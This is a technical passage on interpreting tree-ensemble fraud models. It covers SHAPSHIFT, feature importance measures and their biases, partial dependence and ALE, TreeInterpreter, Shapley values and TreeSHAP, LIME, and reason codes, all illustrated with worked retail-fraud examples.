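The idea of a most typical tree makes less sense in a boosted ensemble, where each tree has a different function. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between early and late trees, but its measure is easy to misread. The paper aims to explain why a model's average score changes between two sets of cases, such as last month's orders and this month's. For each tree, it calculates the percentage of the change that the tree's questions leave unexplained.

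The method sorts both sets of orders into the tree's leaves and calculates the whole ensemble's average score in each leaf. Suppose the tree's only question is whether the device is new:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders from new devices | 10% | 20% |
| Ensemble's average score, new devices | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble's average score, familiar devices | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average score overall | 0.095 | 0.150 |

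The overall average rose by 0.055, partly because more orders came from new devices and partly because the ensemble scored those orders higher. The effect of each change depends on which is applied first, so the method uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect over both sequences. This attributes 0.0475 to the larger share of new devices and 0.0075 to the higher scores. The tree's split explains only the effect of the larger share, leaving about 14% of the rise (0.0075/0.055) unexplained.

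Bewley and colleagues tried this on a breast cancer dataset, comparing cases from January 1989 with later ones. They trained a random forest and a boosted ensemble, each with 100 trees of eight leaves. The average tree left 11.5% of the change unexplained in the forest and 19.7% in the boosted ensemble, while the best tree left 0.4% in the forest and 0.5% in the boosted ensemble. Early trees in the boosted ensemble tended to leave less unexplained than late ones, and the best was the 14th. The forest had no such trend. They saw the same pattern in other boosted ensembles and suggest that late trees correct errors in ever smaller groups of cases, so their splits rarely describe the data as a whole.

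The 99.5% figure is based on the 14th tree's questions and the scores from all 100 trees, not on the tree's own leaf values, so it doesn't measure how much the tree contributes to the ensemble's scores. The tree could be useless for predicting any individual case. A low unexplained percentage can also hide changes that cancel out within a leaf, for example if scores rise for one group and fall for another. The 14th tree was the best of 100 for one particular change, so a different tree might be best for another month's change. In 250 comparisons of US census data from different states and years, the best tree left less than 6% unexplained on average, but the median tree in a forest did substantially worse. A fraud team could use the method to find out why alerts doubled in April, but not to explain why one customer's order was flagged.

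### What a search of all the trees can find

Individual trees are poor summaries of an ensemble, but a program that lists every question in the ensemble can show for certain whether any tree uses a forbidden variable such as nationality. The list also exposes thresholds that make no sense for real customers. A question like "days since last purchase under −0.5?" probably means that someone recorded missing values as −1 and the model learned to use missing data when scoring orders. The list often reveals leaked information too, meaning facts that nobody has when the model scores an order. If the training data include the number of notes written by the disputes team, the model will look excellent in tests but fail in use, because those notes appear only after a customer complains.

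Reading a few trees is not enough to find a leaked feature in a forest. If training tries a random ten of 100 features at each question, a leaked feature that beats all the others will appear in the first question of only about one tree in ten. Someone who checked the first questions of five trees would miss it 59% of the time, whereas a search of all 500 would find it. In a boosted ensemble without random feature selection, the first few trees are the best place to look, because later trees correct the errors that remain.

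Explaining why a model's average prediction changed can also raise questions about the model. In one of Bewley and colleagues' examples, a tree with 1,000 leaves predicted who had public health insurance. The average prediction rose from 0.29 to 0.35 between two mixtures of US states, and the largest cause was a fall in the share of disabled people who lived in Alaska, from 78% to 29%. The tree had learned to treat disabled people in Alaska differently from those elsewhere. An auditor who found a similar split in a benefit fraud model could ask whether place of residence should count at all.

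Finding a forbidden variable in the trees doesn't show how much it affects the score, but the leaf values sometimes set an upper limit. Suppose nationality appears in only three trees of a boosted ensemble, whose leaf values all lie between −0.01 and +0.01. Changing a person's nationality can then move the total by at most 0.06, which changes the final score by at most 1.5 percentage points. If nationality appears in 200 trees with larger leaf values, the limit is too high to be useful. Even if a search doesn't find nationality in any tree, it may still influence the score, since the preferred language on an account can carry much of the same information.

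## Ranking the features a model relies on

Searching an ensemble's trees can show that some tree uses the customer's country, but not whether country matters more than order value. Feature importance rankings give each feature one number for the whole model, and auditors usually see them as a bar chart. Following common practice, *Interpretable Ensemble Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) trains a random forest and an XGBoost model on card payments, uses SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes TreeSHAP) to find the most influential features, and presents this as a gain in transparency. However, at least four calculations can produce such a chart, and they can rank the same model's features differently.

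### Four measures of importance

The simplest measure is the split count, the number of splits in the ensemble that test a feature. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) call it naive in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. It counts a split that sorts every order the same as a split near the bottom of a tree that sorts only three orders.

Impurity importance also takes into account how well each question separates fraud from honest orders. The usual yardstick is the Gini impurity of a group of cases, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of fraud. It is 0 if all the cases are alike and 0.5 if half are fraudulent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 past cases are fraud, and a tree's first question is whether the device is new:

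| Group | Cases | Frauds | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 0.18 |
| New device | 200 | 80 | 0.48 |
| Familiar device | 800 | 20 | 0.049 |

The weighted impurity after the question is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.049 = 0.135, so a decrease of 0.045 counts toward the device's importance. If the next question splits only the 200 cases with new devices, the program multiplies the decrease there by 0.2, because the question affects only a fifth of the cases. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of its decreases across all trees, divided by the number of trees.

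For boosted ensembles the equivalent is gain, the amount by which a split reduces the error that training tries to minimise. Some rankings use the total gain and others the average per split. *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses the average and warns that a yes/no feature with a few decisive splits can outrank a numeric feature that the model uses often. If "new device" has 5 splits with an average gain of 20, and order value has 200 splits with an average gain of 3, "new device" ranks higher on average gain but lower on total gain, with 100 against 600. Rankings also depend on the software's default. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that LightGBM's scores count splits and CatBoost's use gain.

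Permutation importance ignores the structure of the trees. A program takes cases with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among them, and scores them again. The importance is the rise in the average error:

(1/N) Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ with the feature shuffled)) − (1/N) Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ))

Here f is the model, yₙ is the outcome of case n, and L is the penalty for a wrong score. Each tree in a random forest can be tested on its out-of-bag cases, the roughly one third of the training data that its random sample leaves out. The choice of L matters in fraud detection because fraud is rare, so a feature can be essential for catching it and still have little effect on the percentage of payments the model classifies correctly.

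The fourth measure uses Shapley values, which divide each case's score among its features. It ranks features by the average absolute size of their shares over the cases the analyst picks. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes, so it measures how far a feature moves the scores, whether or not it makes them more accurate. A feature that adds only noise can therefore rank high.

The retailer's two-question tree shows how the measures can differ. If the retailer flags every order that scores 0.80, meaning those over $500 from new devices, the four measures are:

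| Measure | New device | Order over $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 1 |
| Impurity importance | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Rise in error rate after shuffling | 5% to 25% | 5% to 25% |
| Average size of Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The amount has twice the impurity importance of the device (0.16 versus 0.08) only because the tree tests it second, after the device test has removed the orders from familiar devices. If the tree tested the amount first, every order would keep its score, but the two importance values would swap. Permutation importance depends only on the scores, so it ranks the two features equally in both trees.

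### Features that win by chance

When the training program searches for the best split, it can divide a yes/no feature in only one way. It can divide an unordered feature with four categories in seven ways and one with 20 categories in 524,287 ways, so the feature with 20 categories has many more chances to separate the training cases by luck. Fraud data contain many features with many unordered categories, such as merchant type and postcode.

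Strobl and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 120 cases and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, impurity importance still favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. They then made the two-category feature predictive, but impurity importance failed to pick it out even when the outcome had a 30% chance in one category and a 70% chance in the other.

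Permutation importance averaged about zero for the noise features, but it varied so much for those with many categories that one of them could rank first in a single run. It ranked the real signal first in 93% of 1,000 runs when the signal was strongest and in 19% when it was weakest, which is no better than picking one of the five features at random. These figures rose to 99% and 37% with samples drawn without replacement and a different kind of forest, which chooses each feature using a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories.

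Impurity importance also uses the same cases twice, once to choose a split and once to judge it. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) likens this to testing a model on its own training data. The resulting bias is worse in deep trees, as Li showed in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019). Near the bottom of a deep tree, each group contains only a few cases, so almost any feature can separate them, even a randomly assigned customer number. Shapley averages have a similar problem if the analyst computes them on the training data, according to *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020).

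One remedy is to measure each split's improvement on out-of-bag cases. Another is to give every feature a shuffled copy, which can reduce impurity only by chance. When a split uses the copy, the program subtracts the decrease in impurity from the real feature's total. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) found that this removes the bias towards features with many categories and takes barely longer than the ordinary calculation.

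Uncorrected rankings still do badly in recent tests. *RoSHAP* (2026) simulated data in which ten features carried a signal and the rest were noise. Only four of the ten were among the top 12 features in a single run of SHAP, and the strongest signal got little or no credit. Gain ranked several real signals far below the noise. The paper's own method, which combines SHAP values from repeated model fits, did better, but it had an advantage because its developers designed the test.

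### Correlated features

When two features record nearly the same fact, a forest can split the impurity importance between them. Suppose "new device" has an importance of 0.12 and the order's value 0.10. If the retailer adds a feature for whether the browser cookie is new, some trees use the device and others the cookie. Each then gets roughly 0.06, and the order's value ranks first, although the model relies on the newness of the device as much as before. Permutation importance can make both features look unimportant, because when one is shuffled, the model can still get much of the same information from the other. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) warns insurers about this masking.

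In a boosted ensemble, credit tends to pile up on one of two correlated features. If the first tree uses the device, for example, it removes part of the shared signal from the errors that later trees correct. Both features become less useful, but the device keeps a slight edge, which grows over hundreds of trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads call this first-mover bias in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026). In their simulations, the concentration of credit within a group of five equally important features grew with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged the Shapley values of many independently trained models. On a breast cancer dataset, the average correlation between rankings from repeated runs was 0.376 with a single tuned model per run and 0.925 with averaging.

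The same team proved that no ranking method can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose one model relies more on the device, and an equally good retrained model relies more on the cookie. A faithful ranking has to change between the two, putting the device first for one model and the cookie first for the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or declare a tie.

They also measured how often features swap places in the ranking between retrained models, using 435 pairs of features in the breast cancer data. With Shapley averages, 41% of the pairs swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons. With permutation importance, 91% did. Some of these swaps came from using different test cases each time. Correlation alone wasn't enough to cause frequent swaps. Two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped in 48% of comparisons, but two with a correlation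 of 0.82 and clearly different importance swapped in only 2%.

These swaps matter less to an auditor examining one production model, since its ranking can be right even if next month's model ranks the features differently. But they make it risky to treat the ranking as a finding about fraud.

Averaging over many models shows which features models of this kind tend to use, rather than which features one particular model uses. Researchers disagree about how to do it. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends combining the models first and then ranking the features of the combined model. For Shapley values, the order makes no difference if the analyst averages the models' raw totals and keeps the plus and minus signs until the end, because Shapley values add up across models as they do across trees. The order matters more for measures based on prediction error. By the paper's formula,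 if ten models have outputs with a correlation of 0.5, the importance estimate from the combined model has about 55% of the error left after averaging ten separate estimates. Either result describes the production system only if the organisation deploys the combined model.

### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Shuffling account age to measure its importance can produce an account opened yesterday with 300 past purchases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's scores for them are arbitrary, and the resulting errors can make correlated features look more important than they are.

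Borgonovo and colleagues simulated ten features and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. This cut the true importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033, since each now added little to the other. Ordinary shuffling still gave both values near 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, and higher values for a random forest. Shuffling only the part of each feature that the others can't predict gave values close to the truth for the linear model and the neural network, but more variable ones for the forest. The forest did better on real house prices, where impossible cases barely affected its ranking. A forest can't predict a value outside the range of its leaves, which limits the error such cases can cause. In a linear regression on the same data, one feature's importance fell from about 220 to 0.72 after the correction.

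*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed an older remedy, which shuffles a feature only among cases that have similar values for the features correlated with it. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) used this conditional measure as the truth in one simulation. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two most important features last, because the other six were correlated and their scores were too high. The conditional measure becomes impractical for large datasets, so Foote and Krizanc propose checking the ordinary scores by measuring how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases in the leaves it reaches. They treat a feature's score as unreliable if this distance is unusually large compared with the distance for an added random feature. The check grew weaker as they increased the number of features from 10 to 250, and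 many fraud models have hundreds.

The conditional measure instead shows how much a feature adds to what the others already provide, so a near-copy of another feature gets a low value even if the model uses it heavily.

### Whether a feature raises or lowers the score

A partial dependence plot shows whether new or old accounts score higher, which a feature ranking with account age at the top doesn't show. For each value v of a feature, the program sets that feature to v in every case, leaves the other features alone, and plots the average score, (1/N) Σ f(v, the other features of case n).

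In the retailer's tree, the partial dependence on order value is 0 up to $500 and 0.40 above it. Yet no order's score would change by 0.40 when its value passes $500, because the score rises from 0 to 0.80 for new devices and doesn't change for familiar ones. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw one line per case, so they would show both groups. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) explains that the partial dependence curve is the average of those lines.

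Partial dependence also creates impossible cases. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, gives the example of a plot for height that sets everyone to 1.80 m, including people who weigh 10 kg. In fraud data this can distort a curve badly. Consider a model with these scores:

| Account | Share of customers | Score if under a month old | Score if older |
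|---|---|---|---|
| Few purchases | 30% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Many purchases | 70% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Almost no real accounts are less than a month old with many purchases, and the 0.90 score for such accounts comes from a few records with wrong opening dates. The partial dependence is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.72 for a new account and 0.065 for an older one. The plot therefore shows the score dropping by about 0.65 at one month, while the score of a real new account drops by 0.20.

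Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by making only small changes to real cases. The program cuts the feature's range into short intervals. It scores each case with the feature set to the lower and then the upper end of its interval, averages the differences within each interval, and adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest. It then shifts the curve so that its average is zero. In the example, nearly all accounts between three and five weeks old have few purchases, so the ALE curve drops by 0.20 at one month.

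Plotting the average score of the real accounts at each age avoids invented customers but mixes the effect of age with the effect of purchases, as *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), the paper that introduced ALE, points out. An ALE curve for one feature is harder to interpret than a plot of two when those features nearly always move together, because the curve describes a change that rarely happens alone.

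### A low rank can hide a large effect

If a benefit agency's model adds 0.30 to the scores of the 1% of claimants who prefer a certain language, the average size of the language feature's Shapley value is only about 0.006. A feature that moves everybody's score up or down by 0.02 ranks well above it. Permutation importance is also low, because shuffling the language changes only about 2% of the scores. But for that 1% of claimants, language may determine whether the agency investigates them.

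An auditor concerned about a particular group can compute the Shapley average on that group alone, where the language feature would average about 0.30. To find out whether the model uses a feature at all, it is better to shuffle the feature and check whether any scores change than to check whether accuracy changes. Ordinary shuffling suits this test because shuffling a feature that the model ignores can't change any score.

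Proxies make low ranks even harder to interpret, because nationality can affect the scores through them without appearing in the ranking. Caraker and colleagues describe a lending model in which postcode, a proxy for race, is correlated with income. Postcode could rank third, then eighth after retraining with a different random seed. They proved that if two correlated features are about equally important, two audits of separately trained models will disagree half the time about which one matters more. A rank of eighth is therefore weak evidence that a lender doesn't discriminate by postcode. Comparing how often the model wrongly flags people in different groups is a more direct test.

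### What a ranking can support in documentation

Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting correlated features as a group, with the group's total share of the attribution, an estimate of how often its members swap places after retraining, and a note that they are interchangeable. They recommend retraining the model five times to find unstable pairs, then averaging at least 25 models to get a stable order. In their simulations, averaging 25 models cut swaps to under 1%. In the breast cancer data, the most unstable pair still swapped in 30% of comparisons with 25 models, so it is sometimes more accurate to report a tie.

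The entry should also name the measure, the model version and the cases used to produce the ranking. With these details, a ranking can support a statement such as "on last quarter's payments, the device features moved the scores more than any other group". Leaked information, such as the disputes team's notes, tends to rank near the top, so a ranking can also help a validator find it.

As in a single tree, though, the features need meaningful names so that an auditor can judge whether they belong in a fraud model. In a widely used public card-fraud dataset, 28 of the 30 features are anonymous mixtures of the original ones, labeled V1 to V28 (de Lima and Pisani, 2026, *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*).

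A ranking can't show that new devices cause fraud, or that the model treats customers of different nationalities fairly. It also can't explain any one alert. In the retailer's tree, the device and the amount tie for first place, but a $900 order from a familiar device scores 0 only because the device is familiar. If the retailer gave its top-ranked features as the reason for every decision, all its customers would get the same explanation.

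## Explaining one alert

In the retailer's two-question tree, a $900 order from a new device scores 0.80, while the average order scores 0.20. A feature attribution divides the 0.60 difference between the device and the amount. The path through a tree this small is enough to explain the alert, but attributions are a common way to explain an alert from an ensemble. Jesus and colleagues gave the retailer's analysts attributions from TreeInterpreter, TreeSHAP and LIME. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP use the structure of the trees, whereas LIME needs only the model's scores.

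### Following the path with TreeInterpreter

TreeInterpreter follows the order down the tree and compares the average score of past orders at each step. All past orders average 0.20, those from new devices average 0.40, and those over $500 from new devices average 0.80. The method credits each change to the feature tested at that step, so the device gets +0.20 and the amount +0.40. In a forest, it repeats this for every tree and averages the results. The *treeinterpreter* package reports each prediction as the overall average plus one contribution per feature.

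*Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) describes this kind of calculation for forests. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes its use at the Dutch insurer Achmea, where a model for fraud in sick leave insurance combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each. The model contained 1.3 million questions, but each explanation fitted into a bar chart of at most 49 features.

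A weakness this method shares with impurity importance is that the credit each feature gets depends on the order of the tree's splits. If the retailer's tree split on the amount first, the amount would get +0.20 and the device +0.40, though every score would stay the same.

Features lower on the path get more credit, and the gap grows with the length of the path. Suppose a tree scores an order 0.80 if four independent facts are all true and 0 otherwise, and each fact holds for half of all orders. The average score at each step along the path is then 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80. The first feature gets +0.05 and the last gets +0.40, although the score would be 0 if any one of the four facts were false. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that the features near the top are probably the most important, because the training program chose them first.

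A feature's credit can fall even when the model starts to rely on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with a medical example, and it can also happen in the retailer's case. Suppose a new model works like the old one but adds 0.10 to the score of every order over $500. The amount now separates the orders better than the device does, so the tree splits on it first. The $900 order from a new device scores 0.90. The average score is 0.25 and large orders average 0.50, so TreeInterpreter gives the amount +0.25, down from +0.40.

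Forests reduce the problem because their trees split on features in different orders. If half the trees split on the device first and half on the amount first, TreeInterpreter would give each feature +0.30 on average. Real forests don't mix the orders this evenly, since strong features tend to be near the top.

### Shapley values and their axioms

Shapley values don't depend on a single feature order because they average over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a fraud model, the players are the features and the proceeds are the score.

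Let v(S) be the average score when only the features in the set S have the order's actual values and the others are unknown. For the $900 order from a new device, v is 0.20 with nothing known, 0.40 with only the device or only the amount known, and 0.80 with both known. If the device becomes known first, it adds 0.20 and the amount then adds 0.40. If the amount becomes known first, the two numbers swap. Averaged over both cases, each feature adds 0.30.

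With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all M! sequences in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

Lundberg and colleagues use three axioms, or required properties, to justify this formula:

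- Local accuracy: the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average. Here, 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.80.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to v as before, whatever else is known, its share doesn't fall. In the new model that adds 0.10 to large orders, the amount's share rises from +0.30 to +0.35.
- Missingness: a feature that never changes v gets a share of 0.

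For a given v, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies all three. TreeInterpreter satisfies local accuracy and missingness but not consistency.

The equal split also matches many people's intuition. In the 2018 study, 34 online participants saw a tree with the same structure as the retailer's, in which a fever and a cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80. They were asked to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was 30 each. Fewer people gave more to the symptom tested first, and fewer still gave more to the one tested last, as TreeInterpreter does.

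Shapley values can look odd when features move the score in opposite directions. A $40 order from a new device scores 0, but the device gets +0.10 and the amount gets −0.30. The device's value is positive because a new device raises the average score before the amount is known. An analyst would be wrong to read "new device, +0.10" as a sign that this order is slightly suspicious, since the tree gives it the lowest possible score.

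### Why TreeSHAP is fast

The retailer's production model has 111 features, which form 2¹¹¹ possible sets, or about 2.6 × 10³³, too many for any computer to go through one by one. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values without going through every set.

The slow version of the calculation finds v(S) by walking down a tree. When a split uses a known feature, the program follows the branch that matches the order. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. In the retailer's tree, the leaf with 0.80 gets a weight of 1 if both features are known, ½ if one is, and ¼ if neither is. Multiplying these weights by 0.80 gives the values of v above.

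TreeSHAP saves time because most features have no effect on a particular leaf. A leaf six questions down depends on at most six features, so knowing any of the other 105 doesn't change its weight. The Shapley formula depends on the size of S, so TreeSHAP also has to track sets of different sizes separately. It carries a short list down the tree, with one entry for each possible number of known features on the path. Each entry holds the combined weight of all the sets of that size.

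At every question the program updates the list, first undoing the earlier update if the path has already tested the same feature. At the leaf, it removes one feature at a time to work out how much that feature changed the leaf's weight. It multiplies the change by the leaf's value and adds the result to the feature's share. Finally, it adds up each feature's shares from all the trees.

The running time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. For the model in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, which has 300 trees with up to 64 leaves and a maximum depth of six, this comes to about 690,000 basic steps. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

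### What it means to leave a feature out

A model needs a value for every feature, so a program can't leave one out without putting something in its place. The axioms don't specify what to put there, because they fix the division of the score only after someone has defined v.

Suppose another retailer's model scores an order 0.40 if the device is new and 0 otherwise. Half of all orders come from new devices, so the average score is 0.20. The data also contain a "foreign address" feature, which the model ignores. In past orders, the address was foreign exactly when the device was new. Now suppose an order arrives from a new device with a foreign address.

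Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown features from past orders that share the known values. All past orders with a foreign address came from new devices, so knowing the address alone raises the average prediction to 0.40. Whichever feature is added first gets the full 0.20, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over both sequences, each gets +0.10.

Interventional Shapley values keep the known values and fill in the unknown ones from randomly chosen past orders, even if the resulting combination never occurs. With a foreign address and a randomly drawn device, the average score is still 0.20, so the device gets +0.20 and the address gets 0.

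Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". This example strongly supports interventional values. The model never reads the address, so a customer who corrected it would keep the same score, and an analyst who saw +0.10 beside it would be misled about the calculation. Lundberg and colleagues defined v by conditioning in *Explainable AI for Trees*, and Lundberg, Erion and colleagues defined it by intervention in a later paper, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*.

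Interventional values, like partial dependence plots, depend on how the model scores impossible cases. In the account-age example, a new account scores 0.30 with few purchases but 0.90 with many, a combination that almost no real account has. Because new accounts are rare, the overall average is about 0.065. For a new account with few purchases, the interventional shares are about +0.43 for its age and −0.19 for its purchases. The negative share comes almost entirely from comparing the account with new accounts that have many purchases. The conditional shares are about +0.22 and +0.02, which describe real customers better.

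Conditional values can also help an auditor who wants to know whether the score carries information about a protected characteristic that the model doesn't use. They can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with it, so an auditor who finds a link still has to check the trees. They are hard to estimate when a model has many features, because few past orders match on all the known features.

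TreeSHAP's third setting, path-dependent, needs no background data because it uses the counts of training cases stored in the tree. The walk down the tree above uses the same weighting. In the later paper, Lundberg and colleagues describe the path-dependent setting as an approximation of the interventional calculation. When features are correlated, its results can differ from those of the other two settings.

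For example, suppose that 80% of orders from new devices in the retailer's data were over $500, but only 20% of those from familiar devices. Half of all orders still come from new devices, and an order still scores 0.80 only if it has both features. The average score is now 0.32, which leaves 0.48 to divide:

| Method | v(device) | v(amount) | Device's share | Amount's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
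| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Interventional | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Path-dependent, device at the top | 0.64 | 0.40 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Path-dependent, amount at the top | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.12 | +0.36 |

When the tree asks about the device first, it stores separate amount counts for new and familiar devices, so those counts reflect the correlation between device and amount, while the device counts come from all orders and don't reflect it. In the path-dependent setting, the shares therefore depend on the sequence of questions, as they do in TreeInterpreter, although they still satisfy the axioms for their own version of v.

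Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight definitions, including one that replaces every unknown feature with zero. For "days since last purchase", zero means that the customer bought something today, not that the value is unknown.

Even with the interventional method, the retailer must choose which past orders to use as the background. If it uses all orders, the $900 order's shares are +0.30 each. If it uses only honest orders, which average 0.05 in the toy tree, the shares are +0.375 each and explain why the order differs from a typical honest one. If it uses only fraudulent orders, both shares are 0, because those orders all score 0.80, the same as this one. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, tried all-honest and all-fraudulent backgrounds on a public card-fraud dataset. The explanations for a single decision tree stayed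 fairly consistent, but those for a random forest and a boosted ensemble were more sensitive to the choice. An explanation in an audit file should therefore name the method, the definition of v and the background data.

### Fitting a simple model nearby with LIME

LIME treats the model as a function that takes in a case and returns a score. To explain one order, a program:

1. makes thousands of altered copies of the order by changing some of its features;
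2. scores each copy with the fraud model;
3. gives more weight to copies that resemble the original;
4. fits a linear model to the weighted scores and reports its largest coefficients as the explanation.

In the toy tree, the $900 order from a new device scores 0.80. Changing it to a familiar device, a small amount, or both lowers the score to 0. If all four cases count equally, the best linear fit starts at −0.20 and adds 0.40 for the new device and 0.40 for the large amount. It therefore predicts 0.60 for the original order instead of 0.80, because adding two separate effects cannot reproduce a rule that needs both facts at once.

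The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If changing one fact halves a copy's weight and changing both cuts it to a quarter, each coefficient rises to about 0.53 and the prediction to 0.71, even though the fraud model and the order are the same. An analyst who sees +0.40 on one screen and +0.53 on another may think the second order is riskier.

Despite these differences, LIME's linear fit gives the Shapley values under two conditions. It must weight each set S of known features by (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size, and the shares must add up to the score's distance from the average. In the toy tree, this means finding two shares that add up to 0.60 and are as close as possible to 0.20 each, the change from knowing either feature alone. Each share is therefore +0.30. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works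 with any model, estimates Shapley values this way from a sample of the sets.

LIME's main advantage is that it works with any model, so a firm could keep the same explanation method after moving from trees to a neural network. But LIME alters copies of the order at random, so two runs on the same order can give different explanations. Jesus and colleagues therefore fixed the random seed and used 5,000 copies per order. Psychoula and colleagues found that on fraud data, which have many categories, the predictions of LIME's linear models often differed considerably from the fraud model's. They attribute this to the way LIME alters the cases.

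### Interactions, thresholds and log-odds

The two shares of +0.30 don't show that the device matters only in combination with the amount. If the $900 order had come from a familiar device, its score would have fallen from 0.50 to 0, a larger drop than the device's share of 0.30. Collaris and colleagues found a larger version of this problem in Achmea's fraud model, where changing one feature at a time barely moved the predictions because they depended on several features together.

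SHAP interaction values separate the combined effect of two features from their individual effects. The calculation starts with v(both) − v(device) − v(amount) + v(nothing), which is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.20 for the $900 order. Each feature gets half of this, so its share of 0.30 is made up of 0.20 on its own and 0.10 from the interaction. An analyst could see that a third of the combined 0.60 comes from the interaction. With 111 features, however, there are 6,105 pairs, too many to show for every alert, and pairs can't fully describe a rule that needs three or four facts at once.

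Attributions also leave out the decision threshold, so they explain why a score differs from the average but not why the organisation acted on it. Suppose the average is 0.20, the retailer reviews orders that score 0.50 or more, and an order scores 0.52. The shares add up to +0.32, and a feature with a share of +0.03 may have tipped the order into review even though it ranks low. One definition in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' comparison comes closer to answering the analyst's question, because it takes the unknown values from past cases with scores in a chosen range, such as just below the threshold.

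Boosted ensembles also have a problem with units. TreeSHAP normally divides the sum of the trees' outputs among the features. For a yes/no outcome, that sum is the log-odds of fraud, but the analyst sees it converted to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the average sum is −3, a score of 0.05, and an order's sum is +1, a score of 0.73, because the device adds 2.5 and the amount adds 1.5. The device raises the score by 0.33 if it is added before the amount and by 0.55 if it is added after. A display that converts "+2.5" into percentage points has to use one of these numbers or their average.

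Lundberg and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that no simple adjustment turns Shapley values for the total into exact ones for the converted score. Their alternative explains the converted score directly by running the trees against one background case at a time and averaging the results. With 200 background cases, as in their experiments, the 300-tree model would need about 3.8 million steps per explanation instead of 690,000. A firm that keeps the log-odds shares to save time can show them as bars without numbers, which will still rank the features correctly on the log-odds scale.

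### From an attribution to a reason code

A reason code is a short sentence that software generates from an attribution. At the retailer, the software sorted the features by the absolute size of their contributions and kept the top six. It then replaced each feature's database name with a description and converted its value into readable units, such as seconds into days. Red marked features that raised the score and green marked those that lowered it. For the $900 order, an analyst might read:

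- This device has never been used on the account (red).
- The order is worth $900 (red).

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a bar chart of the top four features with sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". That sentence gives the value and compares it with other people's, but the reader needs the colour of the bar to tell whether the age raised or lowered the score.

Bad data can also make a correct attribution misleading. At Achmea, a value such as 9999 could stand for missing information, and one condition in the model required a sickness duration under 50 years. Nobody is on sick leave for 50 years, so the condition only checked whether the duration was known. A template that printed "duration of sickness is under 50 years" would be faithful to the model but useless to an investigator, who needs to read "duration of sickness is recorded". Template writers therefore need to know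 how each feature gets its values.

The wording should also distinguish the model's behaviour from facts about fraud. Achmea's fraud experts took the feature contributions for causes, an easy mistake when a reason code reads "suspicious because the device is new". "The model raised the score because the device is new" is longer but doesn't imply that new devices cause fraud.

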